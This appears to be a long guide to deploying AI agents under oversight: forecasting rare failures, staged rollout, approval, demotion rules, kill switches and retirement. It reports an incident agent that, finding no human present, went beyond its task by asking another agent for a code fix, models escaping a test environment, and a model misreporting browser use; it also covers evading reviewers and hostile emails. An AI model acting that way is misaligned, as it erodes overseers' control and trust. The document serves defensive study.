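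Later researchers have found conditions in which the method works less well. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and tried to predict the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that the forecast can be badly wrong when the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This worked in small experiments, but a company that buys a finished model usually can't train it this way.

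*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April 2026, had more success on an easier problem. Estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. The set contained 309 questions, each worded 25 ways, and was split at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both parts.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search in stages for rare failures. They keep the prompts that come closest to a failure, generate variations on them and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the final group represents one in 1,000 of the original prompts. With as few as 200 test runs, they could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers. But they generated the prompts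 artificially and warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in live use.

Williams and colleagues cut real conversations off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

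The researchers' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many, mainly because the replay differed from the live system. Even a perfect replay of 1 million conversations would probably not show a failure that happens once in 10 million.

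The shop is unlikely to run any of these methods in full. Running 1,000 emails 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, as many emails as the agent handles in 100 days. The shop could apply the main idea with only 1,000 runs by picking the ten emails on which the agent came closest to a leak, for example by looking up a stranger's order, and running each 100 times. If any of the 1,000 replies contains a stranger's details, the shop has found a weakness that one pass through the emails missed.

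### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Anthropic built an incident-response agent to do most of the routine work when a production system fails at two in the morning, such as opening a Slack channel, calling in the right people and keeping a record. The agent had passed a careful review, but after a model upgrade it asked another agent for a fix.

Before approving the agent, Clinton's team went through its four questions. The logs contained no personal data. Both the logs and Slack were internal, so an attacker would have needed an insider or a compromised account to plant instructions. The agent could create documents and send Slack messages, but it couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside addresses. Every action appeared in the company's security monitoring, where the team expected to notice anything unusual within minutes.

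Soon after the switch from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the agent found the cause of an incident in a stack trace, a record of the steps a program was running when it failed. Staff later read the agent's reasoning in its logs. It had noted that it had finished its assigned task and that no human was there, and then considered fixing the problem itself.

It had no access to the code, so it asked an agent that did. Anthropic has since made such requests a regular part of its incident response, and people monitor them.

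The first lesson is that trial evidence no longer applies when the model changes. Suppose the agent had handled 300 incidents with Opus 4 and never asked another agent for help. Using the rule of three, the team would have estimated the rate of such requests at below about 1%, which might have been right for Opus 4. But the team had no runs with Opus 4.5. Although the tools and prompts were the same, the model that chose the agent's actions was new.

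The second lesson is that the limits on access worked even though the prediction about the agent's behaviour was wrong. The agent still couldn't change code itself, and the fix had to pass a human review. Clinton adds that staff could see the request because it happened in Slack.

One successful case is weak evidence that such limits will always hold. The agent was trying to help, its request was reasonable, and the reviewer had only one change to check. Review would be harder if a mistaken agent sent dozens of plausible fixes during a busy incident.

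Rerunning old incidents with Opus 4.5 might have revealed the new behaviour in advance, but only in a realistic copy of Slack. If the copy had contained no other agents, the incident agent would have had none to ask. Similarly, if the refund agent can exchange messages with the shop's delivery agent, a trial without the delivery agent can't show what the two might do together.

### Retesting after a change

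The need to retest is now a common concern. Murphy (2026), in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn*, reported in November that seven technology leaders named model changes and agent permissions among their challenges for 2027.

IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* quotes advice to write simple, precise prompts so that different models are more likely to behave alike. This is sensible and may reduce surprises when a model changes. But when Anthropic's team upgraded its incident agent without changing any prompts, the agent's behaviour still changed. A precise prompt can tell a model how to do the expected task without covering what it might do after finishing.

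According to Forrester's *Please test your AI agents like at all*, companies usually retest an agent by running it on a "golden set" of prepared prompts with ideal answers. They often do this only after a noteworthy change, so they could miss smaller changes that also affect the agent, such as an update to a tool or a new format for order records. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals as well, because an agent's surroundings can change even when the agent does not.

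A fixed set is good for comparing an old model with a new one, since both get the same emails. It becomes less useful for estimating live failure rates as the shop adjusts the agent to pass it. After several rounds, a clean result may show mainly that the agent can handle those particular emails. The shop should therefore keep a second set of recent complaints that nobody has used to improve the agent, and apply the rule of three only to that set.

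A golden set also can't contain a behaviour that nobody has seen. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a new model inside OpenAI revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. The shop can do the same on a smaller scale by adding every leak, near miss and successful attack to its golden set.

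The shop should repeat the whole trial for each new model, including the hostile emails and the repeated runs. It should also compare the actions that the old and new models took, even where both reached the right answer. If the new model resolves 980 complaints instead of 960 but has also started looking up other customers' orders, the shop needs to know why it is looking them up before it answers real email. Where the provider allows it, the shop can keep using the old model until these checks are finished. Providers eventually retire old models, so the shop should start testing a replacement well before the old one is retired.

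## Widening use and independence in stages

After its refund agent passes the sandbox trial, the online shop can introduce it to real customers in stages, which is more cautious than giving it all 1,000 daily requests on the first day. At each stage, the shop widens the agent's use or independence only if the evidence from the previous stage supports it.

### Reach and independence

A rollout can increase both the number of people or cases an agent serves and how much the agent may do without approval. The shop might send the refund agent 1% of requests and let it act on them without approval, or send it every request and have a person approve each reply. Some products have separate settings for the two. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that staff share inside ChatGPT. Administrators choose which groups may use them and which actions each connected app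 allows. Actions that change something need a person's approval unless the agent's builder decides otherwise.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do. If the refund agent gains a tool for cancelling orders, it can do more damage even if a person still has to approve each cancellation. The shop should therefore treat adding a tool as a separate step.

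Changing one thing at a time makes failures easier to trace, and software companies already release new versions this way. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook for engineers who run large services, explains how to send a small part of live traffic to a new version, called the canary, and compare it with the version handling the rest. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time because overlapping tests can contaminate each other's results.

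Suppose the shop raises the agent's share from 1% to 10% on a Monday and stops reviewing its replies the same day. By Friday, wrong refunds have risen from one in 100 to three in 100. The new requests may be harder, or the reviewers may have been correcting two mistakes in every 100 all along. If the shop had stopped the reviews without raising the share, it would know the likely cause and which step to reverse.

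Google also considers before-and-after comparisons risky, since other things may have changed in the meantime. It is fairer to compare the agent's requests with those that staff handle in the same week, so that a surge in late Christmas parcels affects both. The shop can do this when the agent handles 10% of requests but not when it handles 100%, which is a reason to keep some requests for staff permanently.

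### From proposals to independence

An agent can become more independent in about five stages. In the first, it only writes down what it would do, while staff handle each request as usual and then compare its plan with what they did. In the second, it does read-only work that staff use, such as finding an order and summarising a complaint. In the third, it prepares actions for a person to approve. In the fourth, it acts first and then notifies someone, and in the fifth, it works alone within a fixed domain.

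The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that issues security guidance, published Josh Woodruff's *The Agentic Trust Framework* in 2026. Woodruff names four levels of agent independence after job titles. He has no separate level for proposals that nobody acts on, but they fit best under Intern, because an Intern agent can't change anything.

| Stage | Level | What the refund agent does | What staff do |
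|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals nobody acts on | Intern | Writes the refund decision and reply it would have chosen | Handle the request and compare afterwards |
| Read-only work | Intern | Finds the order and summarises the complaint | Decide and reply, using the summary |
| Approval of each action | Junior | Prepares the refund and the reply | Approve, change or reject each one |
| Action followed by notice | Senior | Pays, replies and reports both | Read the notices and step in if something looks wrong |
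| Independence within a fixed domain | Principal | Handles ordinary refunds and passes on unusual ones | Handle the exceptions and check samples |

The shop can run the proposal stage on all 1,000 requests from the first day, because nothing the agent writes reaches a customer. It would get a lot of evidence quickly, although it wouldn't learn how customers respond to the agent's replies. The agent would also read real orders, so its memory and logs would need the same protection as the order database.

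Woodruff lists drafting customer replies as a job for a Junior agent and paying refunds within limits as a job for a Senior one. The refund agent does both, so the shop could sensibly give each action its own level. Notifying somebody after the agent acts is useful only if they can still undo the action, and most mistakes in a sent email can't be undone.

The job titles are easy to remember but somewhat misleading, because a promoted agent, unlike a promoted employee, may be given a new model that nobody has tried in the job. Woodruff would also let a Principal agent ask for temporary extra privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise that agents should never be able to change their own privileges, or move on their own from approved low-risk tasks to riskier ones. The two positions are compatible only if someone other than the agent decides on each request.

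The framework's one example is an unnamed healthcare IT team that had narrowly avoided an incident involving an automated process with too much access. The team gave its new agent read-only access for two weeks. The agent summarised operational data and flagged possible problems, and staff reviewed everything it produced. For the next four weeks it could propose fixes, but a person had to approve each one. Staff approved more than 95% of the proposals unchanged, and Woodruff reports that work also got faster.

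Woodruff runs MassiveScale.AI, which sells help implementing the framework. He doesn't report how many proposals the agent made or how many were wrong. His account ends with the agent still at the Junior level, so it provides no evidence about letting an agent act first and report later. The 95% figure is also ambiguous, since inattentive reviewers approve most proposals too.

### Advice and practice on widening access

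The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make three recommendations on what they call progressive deployment:

1. Deploy the agent in phases, with gradually more access and autonomy, and restrict its possible actions where necessary.
2. Increase its independence in small steps, while people continue to oversee and understand it.
3. Evaluate it continuously to decide when to expand its scope and when to take back autonomy or access after failures.

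The agencies' stated aim is to limit the risk until operators and users understand what the agent can't do well. Staff therefore need time to learn about the agent even if it performs perfectly from the start. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. The agencies don't suggest how large the first group should be or how long each phase should last.

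Clinton says Anthropic's default is to enable an agent for a small group, watch the records of what it does, and then expand access. He does not give group sizes.

In a case study that IMDA published, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) describes introducing AI coding assistants in stages. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech employees could use the assistants, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The assistants could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, tried out a controlled route to approved tools and had testers attack it.

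The second phase was beginning when IMDA published the case in May 2026. It extends the assistants to developers in other government agencies, and then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers get the new tool connections first, starting with the design program Figma, so the plan mostly avoids giving new tools to people who are also new to the assistants. GovTech reports some practical lessons, such as problems with network settings, but no failure rates. The case is good evidence that a large organisation can work this way, but not that the phases prevented any harm.

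GovTech could train its first users, and IMDA recommends starting with trained or experienced people. The refund agent's users are customers, whom the shop can't train or select, so it can choose only which requests the agent gets. Easy requests would be safest, but Google wants a canary to be representative, and success on easy requests would be little evidence that the agent can handle harder ones. One compromise is to limit the agent to one kind of request, such as refunds for late parcels, and send it a random share of those.

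### What a small start limits

Sending a new release a small share of traffic at first reduces the harm from a faulty release in proportion to that share. In Google's example, a release that fails on 20% of the requests it receives, but gets 5% of the traffic, causes 1% of all requests to fail.

The table applies this to the refund agent, with at most one $50 refund per request and one leak in every 10,000 requests. It assumes the shop's original design, without the narrow order search.

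| Share of requests | Requests a day | Most it can refund in a day | Expected leaks a year | Data within reach of one bad reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $500 | 0.4 | The whole order database |
| 10% | 100 | $5,000 | 4 | The whole order database |
| 100% | 1,000 | $50,000 | 36 | The whole order database |

The cap limits refunds but not disclosed data, so the refund figures are firm limits and the leak figures are only estimates. Leaks should be rarer at 1% of volume, but the first bad reply could disclose as much data as any reply at full volume.

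Attackers can also reach an agent that handles only a small share of emails by sending more of them. If the shop gives the agent a random 1% of emails, someone who sends 100 hostile ones has about a 63% chance of reaching it at least once. The shop should therefore have the narrow order search in place before the agent answers its first customer.

A small share of requests also produces evidence slowly. If the agent handles ten requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 20 would almost certainly appear within two weeks, but reaching 1,000 requests would take 100 days. The 1% stage therefore helps find common faults but is a poor way to measure rare leaks.

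### How carefully people approve

Having reviewers approve each action protects customers only if the reviewers notice when something is wrong. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People seem to think harder about the plan for a whole task than about each of the many commands within it.

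Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and people working on their own projects may well catch the dangerous command more often. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even testers who had seen few requests approved the command more than 80% of the time.

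A study of everyday tasks supports the same conclusion. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40% of those seven. Fatigue is unlikely to be the reason, since they had only 18 decisions to make.

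Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. About 60% of the unrequested actions went through, mostly because people approved them when asked. Some may have thought the extra actions were useful, and no real money or data was at risk. Still, the result suggests asking a person can delay a decision without improving it.

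People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

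This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety. About 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 32% people supplied missing technical context or corrections. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting to begin with. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

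Stepping in also suits a programmer better than it suits the shop, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible, but its example of one is emailing a customer, which the refund agent would do 1,000 times a day at full volume.

Asking for more approvals may make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 decisions and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer had to check all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and both figures are high partly because the actions were deliberately hard to judge. The decline among Anthropic's testers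 gives the assumption some support.

In the same simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time when the software sent most routine actions for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. This is reasonable if something other than a tired reviewer can reliably identify those actions.

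Over months, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from research on automation that people who mostly supervise a system become worse at noticing its mistakes. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and maintaining their skill at the work itself. If the shop keeps some requests for staff as a comparison group, having reviewers handle those requests would help them stay in practice.

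For the refund agent, approval works best while the rollout is small. At one minute per draft, reviewing 1% of requests takes ten minutes a day. Reviewing 10% takes an hour and 40 minutes, or 25 drafts each for four people. At full volume, each of the four would have to read 250 drafts a day. The shop could require approval for every draft up to 10%, then limit approvals to unusual cases before it widens the agent's share further, so that it still changes one thing at a time.

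### The cost of going slowly

If the agent works well, limiting its use at each stage leaves staff doing work it could do. If staff need five minutes for each request, keeping the agent at 10% leaves them with 900 requests a day, or 75 hours of work. Anthropic argues that people generally give agents less autonomy than the models can handle. It cites an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the longest stretches of unsupervised work in Claude Code lasted around 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures measure different things, and the estimate was for a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for refunds.

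Slow procedures also encourage workarounds. The evidence for this is better than the surveys of shadow adoption because it records what people did. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

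Automatic approval can have serious consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. Some users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of approval requests per session. These reports can't establish how much automatic approval raises the risk without a count of the people who use it and have no trouble. The evidence also concerns people who already had an agent and found it annoying, so it doesn't show whether employees left out of a small first group would find their own.

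The best reply to the objection is that low-risk agents can move faster. Clinton would approve an agent quickly if it reads nothing an attacker could have written. That test is a little too narrow. An agent that only sorts the shop's complaints by topic reads emails from strangers, but if it can't open orders or send anything, the worst it can do is put complaints in the wrong queue. The shop could move it from making proposals to sorting every complaint in a few days. The minimum periods in the Cloud Security Alliance's framework depend on the agent's level, not on what it could damage, so following them would delay the sorting agent for weeks with little benefit.

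Clinton's test can also be too lenient, as Anthropic's incident-response agent showed, so an agent that moves quickly needs enforced controls as much as any other.

Such controls can also replace some of the approvals that slow a rollout. After its first phase, GovTech let developers opt into a sandbox built into the operating system, where the assistants could run some commands without asking each time. This reduced the work of approving commands. The shop can do something similar with refunds. Once the order search returns only the logged-in customer's orders and the mail system accepts only approved templates, a reviewer has little left to catch in a routine $20 refund, so the shop can drop approval for those refunds first.

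## Deciding whether to expand, reduce or end a deployment

Each stage of the rollout ends with a decision. The online shop can expand its refund agent's role by giving it more requests, access or independence. It can reduce the role by taking some of these away while the agent keeps doing useful work, for example by having staff approve its refunds again. Or it can end the deployment by stopping the agent, removing its access and returning its requests to staff. The shop may wait for more evidence, but it should set a date for the next decision, because an agent on trial without a deadline can easily become permanent by default.

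### What the decision depends on

The agent has to do better than the process it replaces, so the shop needs to measure that process too. If staff send one customer's details to another once in 5,000 requests, an agent that does so once in 10,000 is an improvement. The shop has probably never counted its employees' mistakes, but the software that checks the agent's replies for other customers' details can check employees' replies too. The shop also needs to measure savings carefully, because closing a complaint saves nothing if the customer reopens it the next day.

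Errors also differ in severity. A mistaken $20 refund costs $20, while the harm from a leak depends on how much it exposes and whether anyone can reverse the damage. Review keeps some errors from reaching customers but takes staff time. The shop also needs to know how quickly someone can notice a fault and stop the agent, which handles about 42 requests an hour.

The shop can use the money the agent saves to cover a few wrong refunds, but it can't undo the leak of an address, so it should set a maximum leak rate that applies however much the agent saves. It also shouldn't expand the agent's role unless someone on duty knows how to stop it.

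### Gates for promotion

An expansion gate is the set of conditions an agent must meet before it gets more users, access or independence. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework has four levels and five such gates, and an agent must pass all five gates each time it moves up a level.

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | At least 2 weeks as an Intern, over 99% availability | At least 4 weeks as a Junior, over 95% accuracy, over 99.5% availability | At least 8 weeks as a Senior, over 99% accuracy, over 99.9% availability |
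| Security | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also penetration testing | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholder approval | Also a calculation of return on investment | Same as for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | Also analysis of causes and verified fixes | Same as for Senior |
| Sign-off | Technical and business owners | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

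The gates are useful because they make a company agree on a baseline and name the people who must approve. The accuracy figures are less useful because they don't separate minor errors from serious ones. At 1,000 requests a day, an agent that is 99% accurate makes ten errors a day. If all ten are mistaken $20 refunds, the shop loses $200 a day. If even one of the ten is a leak, the shop has 365 leaks a year. The framework also requires a record without critical incidents, which would rule out such an agent, but only if someone notices the leaks.

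A minimum number of weeks provides much more evidence about some agents than others. In eight weeks, the refund agent would handle 56,000 requests. A monthly payroll agent would run only twice, and even one that failed three times in four would have about a 6% chance of succeeding both times. The company would do better to require a minimum number of runs, plus enough time to include events such as month-end or the Christmas rush.

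The order of the security tests also seems wrong for an agent that reads email from strangers. The framework requires adversarial testing only at the last promotion, but it lets a Senior agent issue refunds within limits. By the time of that test, attackers could have been writing to the refund agent for weeks. The shop should test the agent with hostile emails before it answers any customer.

OpenAI advises teams to document three things before they increase an agent's reach: how it could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. Teams should also confirm that someone has approved the extra authority and that monitoring and recovery still work for the wider use, though OpenAI sets no numerical thresholds for expansion. OpenAI recommends incident drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool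 and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

OpenAI's list is more useful than the framework's percentages for deciding whether to change an agent's access. If the shop wants to let the refund agent cancel orders, its 99% accuracy on refunds is little evidence of how well it will handle cancellations. With OpenAI's list, the team would have to consider who might trick the agent into cancelling an order. But no result counts as a failure, so a team could complete the document and expand the agent's access whatever it found. The shop could use the list to decide which errors to measure, then set its own limit for each.

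### Rules for demotion

In the framework, any significant incident automatically demotes an agent from the top level. RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article from a company that sells regulatory data for agents, gives more detailed rules. A critical incident at any level returns the agent to the Intern level, and three minor incidents in one evaluation period move it down one level. A change to the underlying model restarts the whole evaluation.

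The rule about three minor incidents is too strict for a busy agent and too lenient for one that seldom runs. If the refund agent made a minor mistake in one of every 1,000 requests, it would reach three in about three days. The payroll agent could make a minor mistake in every run for two months and keep its level. A limit based on the rate of minor incidents would treat the two agents more equally.

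Immediate demotion also requires staff who can take over the work. An Intern agent can't prepare refunds, so returning the refund agent to that level would leave staff with 1,000 requests a day. At five minutes each, those requests would take more than 83 hours, which is a day's work for about ten full-time employees. A shop that has already moved those employees elsewhere will be tempted to call a critical incident a minor one. The shop should decide in advance who would do the work and how many requests could wait.

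*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a faster system. Software gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Safety makes up 20% of the score but also has its own minimum, so an agent can't make up for unsafe behaviour with speed or accuracy. To be promoted, an agent must keep its score above a threshold for all 50 actions. If its safety falls below the minimum, or the software detects an injection, the agent immediately loses a level.

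Fifty actions are enough to spot a sudden fault but too few to justify letting the agent work independently. If the refund agent makes three tool calls per request, it will reach 50 actions in less than half an hour. By the rule of three, 50 clean actions are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. A stranger might also be able to trigger the demotion rule. If a customer's email contained a known attack phrase and the agent quoted it in a reply, the software might demote the agent even though it had done nothing wrong. The shop could block the reply immediately and have a person decide whether to demote the agent.

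### Working out the value of each request

The shop can combine several of the criteria in one calculation. Each request the agent handles saves $4 in staff time and costs $0.50 to run. A review costs $2.50, since a careful reviewer opens the order as well as reading the draft, and reviewers still miss one serious error in ten. A serious error that reaches a customer costs the shop $1,000 on average. If the agent makes a serious error on a fraction p of requests, the value of each request is:

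With approval: 4 − 0.50 − 2.50 − (0.1 × 1000p) = 1 − 100p

Without approval: 4 − 0.50 − 1000p = 3.5 − 1000p

Letting the agent act without approval is worth more when p, the rate of serious errors, is below about 0.0028, or one in 360 requests. Above that rate, requiring approval is worth more, but once p passes 0.01, the agent loses money even with review.

The shop doesn't know the true error rate, p, so it uses the 95% upper bound from its trial. The rule of three gives this bound when the trial had no errors, and the same method gives a higher bound when there were some.

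| Trial result | Upper bound on p | Value with approval | Value without approval | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 3,000 | 0.001 | $0.90 | $2.50 | Independence |
| No errors in 1,000 | 0.003 | $0.70 | $0.50 | Keeping approval |
| Two errors in 1,000 | 0.0063 | $0.37 | −$2.80 | Keeping approval, with independence ruled out |
| Six errors in 1,000 | 0.0118 | −$0.18 | −$8.30 | Ending the deployment |

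The last result would change if the shop used the average estimate. At six errors in 1,000, a rate of 0.006, each reviewed request is worth $0.40. At full volume, the shop would make $400 a day instead of losing $180, so it would keep the agent and its reviewers. The average is the better estimate of what the shop will earn, but using the bound reduces the risk of relying on a lucky trial.

Running another 2,000 old complaints in the sandbox could settle the matter, and it would cost about $1,000 and harm nobody. If errors continued at the same rate, the shop would have 18 errors in 3,000 complaints and an upper bound of about 0.0089 on the error rate, which makes a reviewed request worth $0.11 even on the cautious estimate. The shop should decide on the size of the second trial before it starts, because if it keeps adding complaints until the result looks good, it will eventually get a good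 result by luck.

Average error rates are riskier as a reason to expand. Two errors in 1,000 is an average rate of 0.002, at which letting the agent act independently is worth $1.50 per request and requiring approval is worth only $0.80. A shop that relied on averages would therefore stop reviewing an agent that had just made two serious errors. It is reasonable to remove a safeguard only if the upper bound on the error rate supports doing so, and to consider both the average and the upper bound before ending a deployment, since ending a good one is also a mistake.

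The results also depend on the assumed costs. If a one-minute review costing $0.80 caught just as many errors, a reviewed request would be worth $2.60 at an error rate of 0.001, slightly more than an unreviewed one. The shop would then keep its reviewers even after 3,000 clean runs.

The $1,000 average is more doubtful, because a few very large leaks could raise it a lot. If one serious error in 100 exposed the whole order database and cost $500,000, the average would be about $6,000. At an error rate of 0.001, each unreviewed request would then lose about $2.50 on average instead of making money. A narrow order search prevents such a leak, so it may do more to justify letting the agent act without review than thousands of extra test runs.

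Even when the value is positive, the leak rate may be too high. At full volume, an error rate of 0.001 means one serious error a day, far more than the 36 leaks a year that the shop wanted to rule out. The shop can use the calculation to decide that an agent isn't worth keeping, but not to decide that customers should accept the leaks.

### Sunk costs

The calculation leaves out what the shop has already spent. If building the agent cost $60,000, that money is gone whether or not the shop keeps the agent, and keeping one that loses $180 a day adds to the loss. Managers often find this hard to accept, especially if they proposed the project, and they may ask for another month of testing after every bad result.

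Future costs and returns can justify keeping an agent that has performed badly so far, but money already spent can't. For example, a $20,000 repair that raised the value of each request from $0.37 to $2.50 would add $2,130 a day at full volume and pay for itself in about ten days. The cost of ending the deployment also counts, including the cost of hiring people to do the work again.

The simplest protection is to write down the conditions for ending the deployment before the trial begins. For example, the shop might end it if, after 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the value of a reviewed request is below zero. A manager can still argue for an exception, but must do so openly. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants of authority to permanent ones. If the agent's permission to act without approval expired after 90 days, somebody would have to make the case for renewing it.

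### Who can stop an agent

Stopping a deployment should be easier than expanding it. *Earned, Not Configured*, an essay on agent autonomy, recommends that every promotion to greater autonomy have a named decider, a recorded reason and an audit entry. In an emergency, anyone should be able to tighten an agent's limits and only have to log the change afterwards. The essay also points out that if anyone who can edit a settings file can raise an agent's independence, the company may end up trusting the agent more just to meet a deadline.

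Pausing the refund agent for an hour costs about $147, because staff would have to handle 42 requests on which the agent would have saved $3.50 each, before counting errors. A leak costs $1,000, so an employee who thinks there is more than about a 15% chance of one in the next hour should stop the agent, even though most such stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Few people will do this if their manager criticises them for every false alarm.

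The person with this authority must also be available. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* puts unauthorised financial transactions and breaches of personal data in its most serious category, which requires a response within an hour. The refund agent works at night, so the shop needs someone on call who can stop it without waking the head of customer service. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expects authorised staff in government agencies to be able to pause or stop an agent when risks emerge.

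Restarting an agent should take longer than stopping it. OpenAI advises companies to document in advance what an agent needs to resume work. The shop could require the security team to confirm the cause and test the fix, and the agent's owner to approve the restart. If the team that built the agent could restart it alone, they would be judging their own work under pressure to clear a backlog.

### Stopping, revoking and rolling back

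As OpenAI warns, stopping an agent's tasks and revoking its credentials are separate steps, and a company that does only one may not stop the harm.

Suppose the refund agent starts putting strangers' addresses in its replies. The manager on duty shuts down the harness, so the model can't take another step. But the mail system keeps sending the 30 replies already in its queue. The delivery agent can also keep reading orders with a token, a temporary credential from the refund agent, until the token expires.

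If the manager had revoked only the credential for the order database, the agent could not have looked up any more orders. But it would still have had access to the mail system and the addresses already in its context, so it could have kept sending them.

The manager should first hold the outgoing mail, because the harm happens there. She can then stop the agent's tasks, block the credential broker from issuing new tokens and revoke those already in use. Finally, she should check the order and mail logs for any activity after the shutdown. A drill would show whether one person can do all this in a few minutes and has the necessary permissions.

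AWS describes an emergency stop for agents whose tool calls all go through a gateway outside the agent. An operator can make the gateway refuse every call, typically within seconds. This blocks new calls but doesn't recall the 30 emails in the queue.

Reducing an agent's role can leave similar gaps, since its level may depend on settings in several places. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), which compares the company's own agent-control software with the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, treats the kill switch, session revocation and rollback as separate requirements. Microsoft acknowledges that its software has no single controller to coordinate a demotion everywhere an agent's permissions are held. An operator could therefore lower one setting and leave a more permissive one in force elsewhere. After a demotion, the shop should have the agent try a refund it is no longer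 allowed to make.

Rolling back can mean restoring an earlier version of the agent or undoing what the agent did. When safety falls below the minimum, AWS's system automatically restores the last version that passed testing and narrows the agent's permissions. Restoring an old version helps when a new prompt or tool caused the fault, but the provider may have retired the model that version used.

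To undo an agent's actions, a team needs records from before each one. If the agent marked 200 orders as refunded by mistake, the shop can restore their earlier status only if it knows what that was. It may recover some of the money, but it can't unsend the emails, so it has to tell the affected customers and needs the logs to identify them.

### Retiring an agent

A company that ends a deployment has to remove more than the model. The Australian Government warns that if government agencies don't retire AI agents promptly, the agents may keep their access or go on acting unintentionally. Its technical standard for AI in government covers planning, shutdown and the additions for agents separately.

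When agencies plan to retire a system, the Australian Government's *Statement 40* requires them to list the components they will shut down or reuse, analyse the effects on operations and the people involved, and announce the retirement. The analysis has to identify dependencies and any alternatives needed to keep services running. The refund agent's dependencies would include the delivery and stock-planning agents that rely on it. If the shop has no record of such connections, it can search the agent's logs for requests from other systems, then turn the agent off for an hour at a quiet time and see what stops working.

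When an agency shuts down an AI system, the Australian Government's *Statement 41* requires it to keep compliance records, disable the resources used only by that system, and securely retire or reuse the rest. This includes wiping servers and storage devices and making sure no data remains in cloud services. For agents, the government's *Decommission* also tells agencies to shut down each agent's processes securely, retire its data and memory, and remove or reuse its tools and logs.

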